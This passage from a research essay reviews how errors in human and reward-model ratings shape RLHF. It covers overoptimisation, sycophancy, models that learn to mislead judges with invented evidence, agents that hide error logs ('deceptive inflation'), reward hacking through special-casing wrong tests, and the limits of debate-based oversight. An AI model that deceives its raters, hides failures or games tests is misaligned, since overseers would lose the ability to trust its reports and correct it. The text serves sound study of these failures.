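$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

When quality and error vary equally, half of each apparent gain is real, so quality never falls as the score rises. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models' errors either had a different distribution or weren't simply random noise.

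Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a law that takes account of the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and trained reward models from language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97–99%.

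In both studies the rater was right by definition, so these results don't support the hope that enough ratings will solve the problem. More data brings a reward model closer to its rater. If the rater prefers "Yangon, definitely", a reward model trained on more ratings will more reliably give that answer the higher score.

Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in 2020 with people as the final judges. They trained a model to summarise text and varied the penalty for moving away from its starting point. As the penalty got weaker, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People disliked these summaries, so the error was in the reward model. It had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Davis suspects that a larger one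 would not make such odd errors.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) judged answers with GPT-4 and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length.

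People can catch this kind of failure because the output looks bad to them. Wentworth objects that the summarisation study could not have detected any other kind. Its final measure was people's preference, so a summary that fooled people would have counted as good.

### Errors of the raters

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described an early example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn from people's ratings how to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball. Predicting the ratings perfectly would not have helped, because people rated the trick highly. Davis points out that the hand learned entirely by trial and error, without the pretraining that makes him more hopeful about language models.

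Language models have a more familiar fault, *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters sometimes approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, and that models trained to be helpful become more sycophantic.

A slight preference among raters can greatly change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters pick the agreeing answer over the correct one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the penalty on moving away from the starting model has strength β = 0.1, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by about 58, so the model agrees 94% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives general conditions under which preference data skews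 the reward and the skewed reward changes the model's behaviour.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. Earlier experiments had mostly produced misleading models on purpose. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, tested whether a model could deceive people when its prompt told it to.

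Wen's group used two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. People judged answers from each model before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers and had three minutes per question. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so at a normal reading speed the judges could read perhaps a fifth of one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

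| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories | model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the model trained on general chatbot preferences. People also became more confident in their wrong verdicts. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories and made subtly fallacious arguments. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

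The programming result is partly a failure of an automated scorer. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because that resembled how the students checked them. The correlation between this scorer and a student's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students' verdicts.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). On these models it did no better than chance, so reading a model's internal activity may work much less well on misleading answers that nobody planted.

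### A challenge to that evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on Wen's experiment and found serious problems in its code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Llama 2's limit of about 4,000 tokens required some cutting, but far less than that. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the resulting examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of the questions.

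They then repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1, complete stories for both models, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. In another run, they used Llama 3.1 but kept the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. The model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

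The rerun covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Chandna's group found milder truncation in the programming task, which cut short about a third of the problems. In a version of their critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result.

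In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers say that truncation is common in popular training software and that developers with little computing power may still have to use it. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long texts either. One commenter answered that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited it on that understanding.

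A reward model without the story reasonably imitates a rater who can't check the facts. But the language model usually couldn't check them either, so it had no correct answer to replace with a persuasive one. In the Myanmar example, the model may have learned the answer when the raters don't know it. Neither group tested that case, which would require showing the full story to the language model but not to the reward model. The corrected run shows that training works much better when both models have the information they need.

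Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but through training on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from hired annotators' judgements. They object that an experiment with these flaws is poor evidence of whether, or how much, standard training on annotators' judgements leads models to mislead people.

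### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study mathematically what happens when a model has information its raters lack. They generously assume that a rater forms beliefs about what happened from whatever is visible, then makes only random mistakes in comparing the expected results, as in noisy rationality. Any systematic error therefore comes entirely from what the rater can't see.

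In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The agent can hide error messages. An empty log could therefore mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the outcomes have these values:

- success: 6
- failure with a visible error: −4
- failure with a hidden error: −5
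- no attempt: 0

Let p be the rater's estimate of the probability that an empty log hides a failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.5 | 3 − 2.5p |
| Does nothing | 0 | −5p |

Hiding errors earns better ratings unless p is at least 0.8, so the rater must be quite suspicious of silence to prevent it. Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. In their simulations of this example, the trained agent changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

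Too much suspicion from raters causes a different failure, *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. Suppose an installation always works and is worth 6 to the user, and a successful one normally leaves an empty log. The agent can produce a long log instead, but having to read it reduces that value by 2. A rater who thinks an empty log has only a 50% chance of meaning success values it at 3 and the long log at 4, so the agent learns to produce the long log.

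In an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, compared the two failures to cleaning the house as a child. Deceptive inflation was like sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification was like carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents were trying to watch television.

The main theorem states that, when ratings lead to the wrong behaviour in this model, at least one of these failures must occur. The reasoning is short. Let J be how good a way of behaving really is on average, and J_obs how good it looks to the rater. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates it, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

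$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

If the behaviour that looks best and the behaviour that is best differ in both J_obs and J, the one that looks best has the higher J_obs and the lower J. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for it, so the right side must be larger too. This means that the rater either overestimates it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is called overjustification. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that what happens completely determines what the rater sees.

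An AI can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without understanding the rater's beliefs or intending to mislead anyone. It can learn by trial and error that quiet logs earn better ratings. Filan suggested that overjustification might even be useful, since it keeps people informed about what a system is doing while they design the next one.

One remedy is to give the learner an accurate account of what raters can see and what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that this is sometimes enough. In their version of the long-log example, unlimited ratings then determine how good each outcome is. In the hidden-error example, even unlimited ratings don't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The ratings determine only an average of the two cases, so a learner could fit them by giving a very high value to succeeding with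 the messages off and a low enough value to succeeding with them on. Lang and colleagues write that, without further assumptions or inductive biases, no algorithm can find the right values among those that fit the ratings.

In four small tests, a learner with the correct account of the rater found the best behaviour in three, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. When the ratings are enough to determine the right values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in what the learner infers. Developers would still have to find out what their raters believe, and those beliefs may differ from person to person.

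### Whether the errors so far are reassuring

Davis considers sycophancy a real problem, but much less frightening than a model that threatens or bribes its raters. He thinks the errors in current systems are mostly mild, and that people can study these systems before their successors become powerful enough to be dangerous. Developers can notice when a model flatters people and correct it.

The KL penalty, which limits drift from the pretrained model, is another reason for hope, though the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. It kept the model from moving too far, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. More encouragingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the reward model's errors more than a smaller one, and its gold score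 peaked at almost the same distance from the start.

Like the penalty in Davis's argument, a limit on drift works better against rare behaviour than common behaviour. Making a model always give a kind of answer that it now gives with probability p takes a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p). If 1% of its answers already contain a confident falsehood, making all of them do so takes a divergence of 4.6, not much more than the 3.6 that comes from picking the best of 100 answers. If one in 500 million answers contains a threat, making all of them do so takes about 20, twice as much as picking the best of 60,000. A limit of 10 would therefore rule out constant threats but not constant confident falsehoods.

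Wentworth's main reply is that people fix the errors they notice, so we would expect a record of mild, visible errors even if there were serious hidden ones. When trial and error fails, it is usually because nobody notices the problem. He also worries about what happens if models with such errors become the basis for later systems or supply the feedback that trains them.

Part of the disagreement is about how strongly future systems will optimise. One reader of Wentworth's conversation with Tyre found the optimistic arguments sensible for training like ChatGPT's, where a model first learns to imitate people and is then trained on ratings of its individual actions, but not convincing for systems that can look for useful new information and build on it.

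There is little direct evidence of how large the hidden errors are. Wen's group needed 150 hours of human evaluation to study two models that were small even in 2024, and the result is now in dispute. A similar study of a current frontier model would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters can't easily check, and these get harder to find as models improve.

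## What would make the data good enough

If the ratings ruled out every harmful reading of what people want, developers wouldn't have to rely on a learner's inductive bias. Tyre proposes doing this through quantity, by giving an AI a trillion examples. Other proposals focus on the few items that raters get wrong, or on improving the raters' judgment.

### A trillion examples

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre imagines showing a powerful AI a trillion situations he would call happy, such as picnics, camping trips and reading on a rainy day, along with near misses, such as going camping and hating it. The AI wouldn't learn his exact concept of happiness, but he doesn't have an exact one. He argues that trainers only have to bound a volume in the space of possible values, rather than hit a single point, and that enough examples could bound it on every dimension that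 matters.

Some dimensions don't matter to him. He wouldn't mind if the AI decided that happy people should live as computer emulations, because what people are made of doesn't seem to affect the value of their lives. But he would be horrified if it produced people who acted as if they were having fun but weren't conscious. The examples therefore have to teach the AI that consciousness matters, but they don't have to settle whether people should be emulations.

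A well-chosen set of a trillion examples could include most combinations of forty yes-or-no features, since there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. But the examples have to vary on the features that matter. Everyone at Tyre's picnics is conscious, so a trillion picnics can't teach the AI whether consciousness matters. Examples of unconscious people could, but only if the raters knew those people were unconscious. Raters who saw only a video would label them happy, and each additional video would add evidence for the wrong rule.

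Wentworth objects that a word can be fuzzy either because it names one concept with blurred edges or because it covers several unrelated things. Suppose Alice asks for a "flurgle", which could mean a chair, a petunia or a volcano, and she doesn't know which she wants. Bob can't satisfy her just by handing her a petunia. Tyre replies that a trillion labelled examples give an AI far more information than one undefined word does, and are more like a million rounds of twenty questions. He also guesses that the different senses of "happiness" overlap enough for there to be something to learn.

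Tyre makes the stronger argument in that exchange, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's main objection that the AI would pursue good ratings instead of happiness. Wentworth thinks things might turn out all right if the AI really pursued a roughly human concept of happiness. But if the raters make the same mistakes throughout, training on a trillion examples still rewards the AI for pursuing ratings.

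### Four standards

Data could be "good enough" in at least four senses, and each leaves something different to inductive bias.

| Standard | What it secures | What it leaves to inductive bias |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain no systematic errors | The raters' rule fits no better than the intended concept | Which of the two the model learns |
| Systematic errors are too rare or irregular to learn from this much data | Learning the errors doesn't pay | Whether the model already has a short description of them |
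| Trusted labels cover items where the intended concept and the rating process differ | The intended concept fits better than the raters' rule | Which of the other rules that fit the trusted labels the model learns |
| The trained model can't exploit the errors | Whatever errors it learns do little harm | How it behaves once it can do more |

Developers can remove systematic errors just by leaving out everything the raters can't judge, but the direct translator and the human simulator will still fit the remaining data equally well.

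Whether errors are too rare to learn depends on the size of the dataset, because with enough ratings, even a rule for rare errors improves the fit enough to justify its added complexity. Data that are good enough because their errors are too rare to learn can therefore become inadequate when developers collect more ratings of the same kind.

Trusted labels on the disputed items provide positive evidence for the intended concept. However, a learner can still match these labels by simulating a better-informed rater instead of learning that concept, as in the case Christiano and colleagues imagined where people operate the vault themselves. Trusted labels are also unavailable for questions that no one can answer.

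Whether a model can exploit an error in the ratings depends on the model as well as the data. The same ratings could be good enough for a chatbot but dangerous for a later system able to exploit errors the chatbot couldn't.

### What it costs to correct a rare error

Suppose raters make a systematic error on 0.1% of items, and a developer has a million ratings. About 1,000 of them are wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. Experts check some ratings at random. The chance that n checks include at least one error is

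$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance of finding at least one error reaches 95% at about 3,000 checks, so discovering that the problem exists takes fairly few checks. Correcting it takes many more. On average, 3,000 checks find three errors and leave 997 in the data. Once those three are corrected, the raters' rule conflicts with three labels on the affected items, while the intended concept conflicts with 997.

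The developer could give the three corrections extra weight, but each would have to count for more than 330 ordinary ratings. One expert mistake would then do as much damage as hundreds of rater mistakes, and a large network could memorise the three corrections as exceptions. For correct labels to outnumber wrong ones on the affected items, the experts would have to find more than half the errors, which would take about 500,000 random checks.

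Making the data good enough takes far less work when the checking is targeted. If someone realises that all the errors are in one kind of item, such as confident claims about subjects the rater never studied, only those items need to be checked.

| Items that might contain the errors | Share of them that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Checks to correct half the errors |
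|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | about 300 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 5 | 1,000 |

If a check takes ten minutes, one expert would need about 40 working years for 500,000 checks and about five months for 5,000.

Replacing the suspicious ratings takes less work than adding enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The developer could delete all 10,000 suspicious items, which make up 1% of the data, then have experts check 1,000 of them and put those back with correct labels. About 100 of those would be items that the raters got wrong, and no wrong labels would remain in the data. By the minimum-description-length calculation, the raters' rule would need about 1,470 bits to record those 100 exceptions among 991,000 labels, so the intended concept would be the better choice even if it took 1,400 bits more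 to describe.

This only works for errors that someone has thought of. For the rest, the developer has to rely on random checks by experts, who also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 1% of correct ratings, 3,000 checks produce about 30 false alarms along with the three real errors. Expert error rates can be much higher. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have physics PhDs, or are studying for them, get as many as 40% of some specialised problems wrong.

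### Correct labels on easy questions

Developers could collect labels only for questions that people answer reliably, and hope the model applies the same rule to harder ones. Hase's group tested this on four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They ranked the questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

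They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no examples at all. Their measure is the *supervision gap recovered*:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after easy training} - \text{accuracy without training}}{\text{accuracy after hard training} - \text{accuracy without training}}$$

Much of this "training" just meant putting eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. With that method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. Most of the other methods, which used 160 examples, gave similar results.

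Easy questions were sometimes the better training data, because people label them more accurately. For the high-school and college questions, Hase and colleagues assumed that labels were wrong twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard ones.

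The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Even 57% is impressive, because a model that imitated an eight-year-old would also have fit the third-grade examples.

However, the result is weaker evidence about human raters than it first seems. Nothing in the examples suggested that an eight-year-old had written the answers, and pretraining includes many exam questions followed by correct answers. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. They also warn that their findings may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

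In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used easy questions to train a model to check answers rather than produce them, since checking is often easier. They took competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and treated the first three as easy. They trained a reward model to grade individual steps in solutions to the easy problems, then used it to score attempts at the hard ones.

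When the reward model helped choose among many attempts, it improved on a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. As a source of rewards for further training, it helped much less with hard problems than with easy ones:

| Source of the training solutions | Easy problems, before and after | Hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (solutions written by GPT-4) | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
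| MetaMath (solutions written by ChatGPT) | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

The last gain amounts to about three more problems out of roughly 260. Still, the trained model scored 34.0% overall, slightly above the 33.0% of the previous best model with this kind of training, which had used problems of every level. Sun and colleagues also found that picking the highest-scoring attempt worked less well than a vote weighted by the scores, and suggest that doing so may exploit the reward model's errors. They assume that the labels on easy problems are good. That is reasonable for mathematics, but it may be hard to say which questions about what makes a life go well are easy.

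### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between many unreliable labels and a few reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They took unreliable labels from a small language model, priced at 10 cents each, and used the datasets' own correct answers as reliable labels, priced at $1 each. These prices are nominal, because Mallen and Belrose have in mind tasks where a reliable label costs far more than a dollar.

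They trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

When the developer had very little money, buying only cheap labels worked best, because they couldn't afford enough good ones to teach the task. When they had plenty, buying only good labels worked best. In between, the model learned most of what it could from cheap labels, and after that a good label helped more than the ten cheap ones it replaced.

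Because the model trains on the good labels last, they don't have to outnumber the cheap ones, as they would if the two were mixed. With a budget of $257, about one label in ten was good, and the combination still beat spending the whole budget on either kind. Corrections to human ratings might also have more effect if developers train on them last. But the good labels in this experiment covered the whole task, whereas three corrections in a million ratings cover almost none of it.

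Larger models needed fewer good labels. About 1,000 labels didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge on a set of exam questions, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92% accuracy with ten labels. This supports the optimists' view that labels mainly indicate a concept the model already has, though OpenAI's earlier training may also have made these questions unusually easy for it.

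Mallen and Belrose also tried getting good labels for the examples the model was least confident about after training on cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 and made little difference at other budgets. It may be a poor way to find systematic errors, because a model that has learned an error well, such as approving "Yangon, definitely", will be confident about it, so those examples won't be selected for good labels.

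### Raters with help

Another approach is to improve the raters' judgement, so that fewer ratings need correcting. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the general idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. Examples include *critique*, in which a model points out possible flaws in an answer, and *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them.

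For the answer "Yangon, definitely", an opposing model could quote an official source that names Naypyidaw as the capital. The rater would then only have to judge whether the source is genuine and quoted accurately. This targets the errors directly, because it gives raters information they lack on the items they would get wrong.

Debate seems to make human judgments more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their errors fell by a little over a quarter, but they were still wrong 42% of the time. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more reliable, so developers could perhaps keep only their verdicts. Judges also improved on related subtopics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

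Results for weak AI judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* finds no such benefit for them, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to label the answers a stronger model trains on. The second paper also notes that critics can invent flaws, which could replace a rater's old errors with new ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. It reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions.

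How a judge is helped affects which errors remain. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the consultant than with a debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Those errors are systematic because they occur when a persuasive model is defending a wrong answer.

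*Human-LLM Deliberation* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose each check passes a false claim 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, three checks will all pass it only 0.8% of the time. If the same misconception causes all three to fail, they will all pass it 20% of the time.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues similarly argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and related methods may fail on tasks without clear criteria for success, because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Human judgement is systematically flawed on such tasks, so they expect some errors to go undetected. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues write that people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already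 believe can cause systematic errors even when they have help.

Irving (2025), who helped invent the debate protocol, writes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that UK AISI's outline of a safety argument based on debate and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point. He discusses ways to strengthen the protocol but expects them to reduce the problem only partly.

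A judge can also be right for the wrong reason, which an accuracy score may not show. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies check whether judges reject a bad solution, not whether they found what was wrong with it. A judge who rejects a false proof because it looks untidy gives a correct label, but will also approve a false proof that looks tidy. The researchers collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors, so that studies can measure whether judges find them.

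They add that judges' accuracy could fall on harder questions for two reasons. The judges might find the debates harder to follow, which needn't reward dishonesty. Or arguing for the truth might become less of an advantage, in which case training would teach the debaters to mislead. Overall accuracy could be the same in both cases.

### Oversight that the model can't outwit

Raters don't have to be perfect if the model can't exploit their mistakes. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's list. Two of them commented on item 20, and neither denied that human errors are systematic. One mostly agreed with the item but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the process's systematic errors. The other was unsure whether people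 could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

Being "smarter than the model" has to include being able to recognise a trick, which greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball fooled people who were much more intelligent than it was.

They also have to keep their advantage as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* describes a 2025 comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger system. For a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the overseen system got stronger. Developers might respond by using each generation of models to help oversee the next, but this works only if each generation is trustworthy enough.

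Tyre asked about an extreme version of this hope, in which researchers had completely solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so that raters knew everything the AI knew. Wentworth said that ratings might then be non-lethal, but he wasn't sure. Training could still favour AIs that never think about whichever effects of their plans people would dislike. It could also select for harmful habits that never appear as thoughts, which raters would miss even if they read every thought. He added that, with such good access to the AI's workings, relying on ratings would be silly and it would be better to set the AI's goals directly.

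### When every label is correct

Correct labels can still produce unwanted behaviour, as Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Each of their programming tasks came with several tests, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails the wrong test, while a hack passes it by treating that test's input as a special case.

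The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and code for each task under a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers discarded every hack, using another language model as a judge and inspecting the results by hand. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, but removed the instruction that encouraged hacking.
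4. They tested the trained model on new tasks of the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more often after training, even though it had trained only on honest code. When the researchers kept the original instruction during training, the hack rate fell.

The probable cause is the reasoning that accompanied the code. In one case, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Across the dataset, the model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. Training reinforced this reasoning as well as the honest code. Because the instruction had been removed, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked.

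Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. *Subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, therefore doesn't fully explain the effect, because it works mainly between copies of the same model.

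The final code was labeled without error, and the training and test tasks were of the same kind, so neither systematic rating errors nor unfamiliar test items can explain the result. But nobody rated the reasoning, and a rater who had might have rejected much of it. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels on one part of a model's output don't control what training does to the rest, but it leaves open whether a model can learn to hack from output that is good throughout.

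Training on the code alone would help separate these possibilities. Several readers suggested it, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. One reader expected that most of the effect would then disappear. Another objected to the claim that training on honest solutions had produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The ordinary training had kept the instruction to hack, so it may partly have taught the model to follow instructions.

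The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The effect also depends on generating answers under one instruction and training on them under another, which developers don't normally do. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack, but they worry that any training that makes a model think more about hacking might make it hack more, no matter how well the reward model detects hacks.

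The same mechanism might be useful. In later work, Azarbal and others reversed the swap. They generated answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers under prompts that tolerate it. This changes what the model learns from its answers without changing how anyone rates them.
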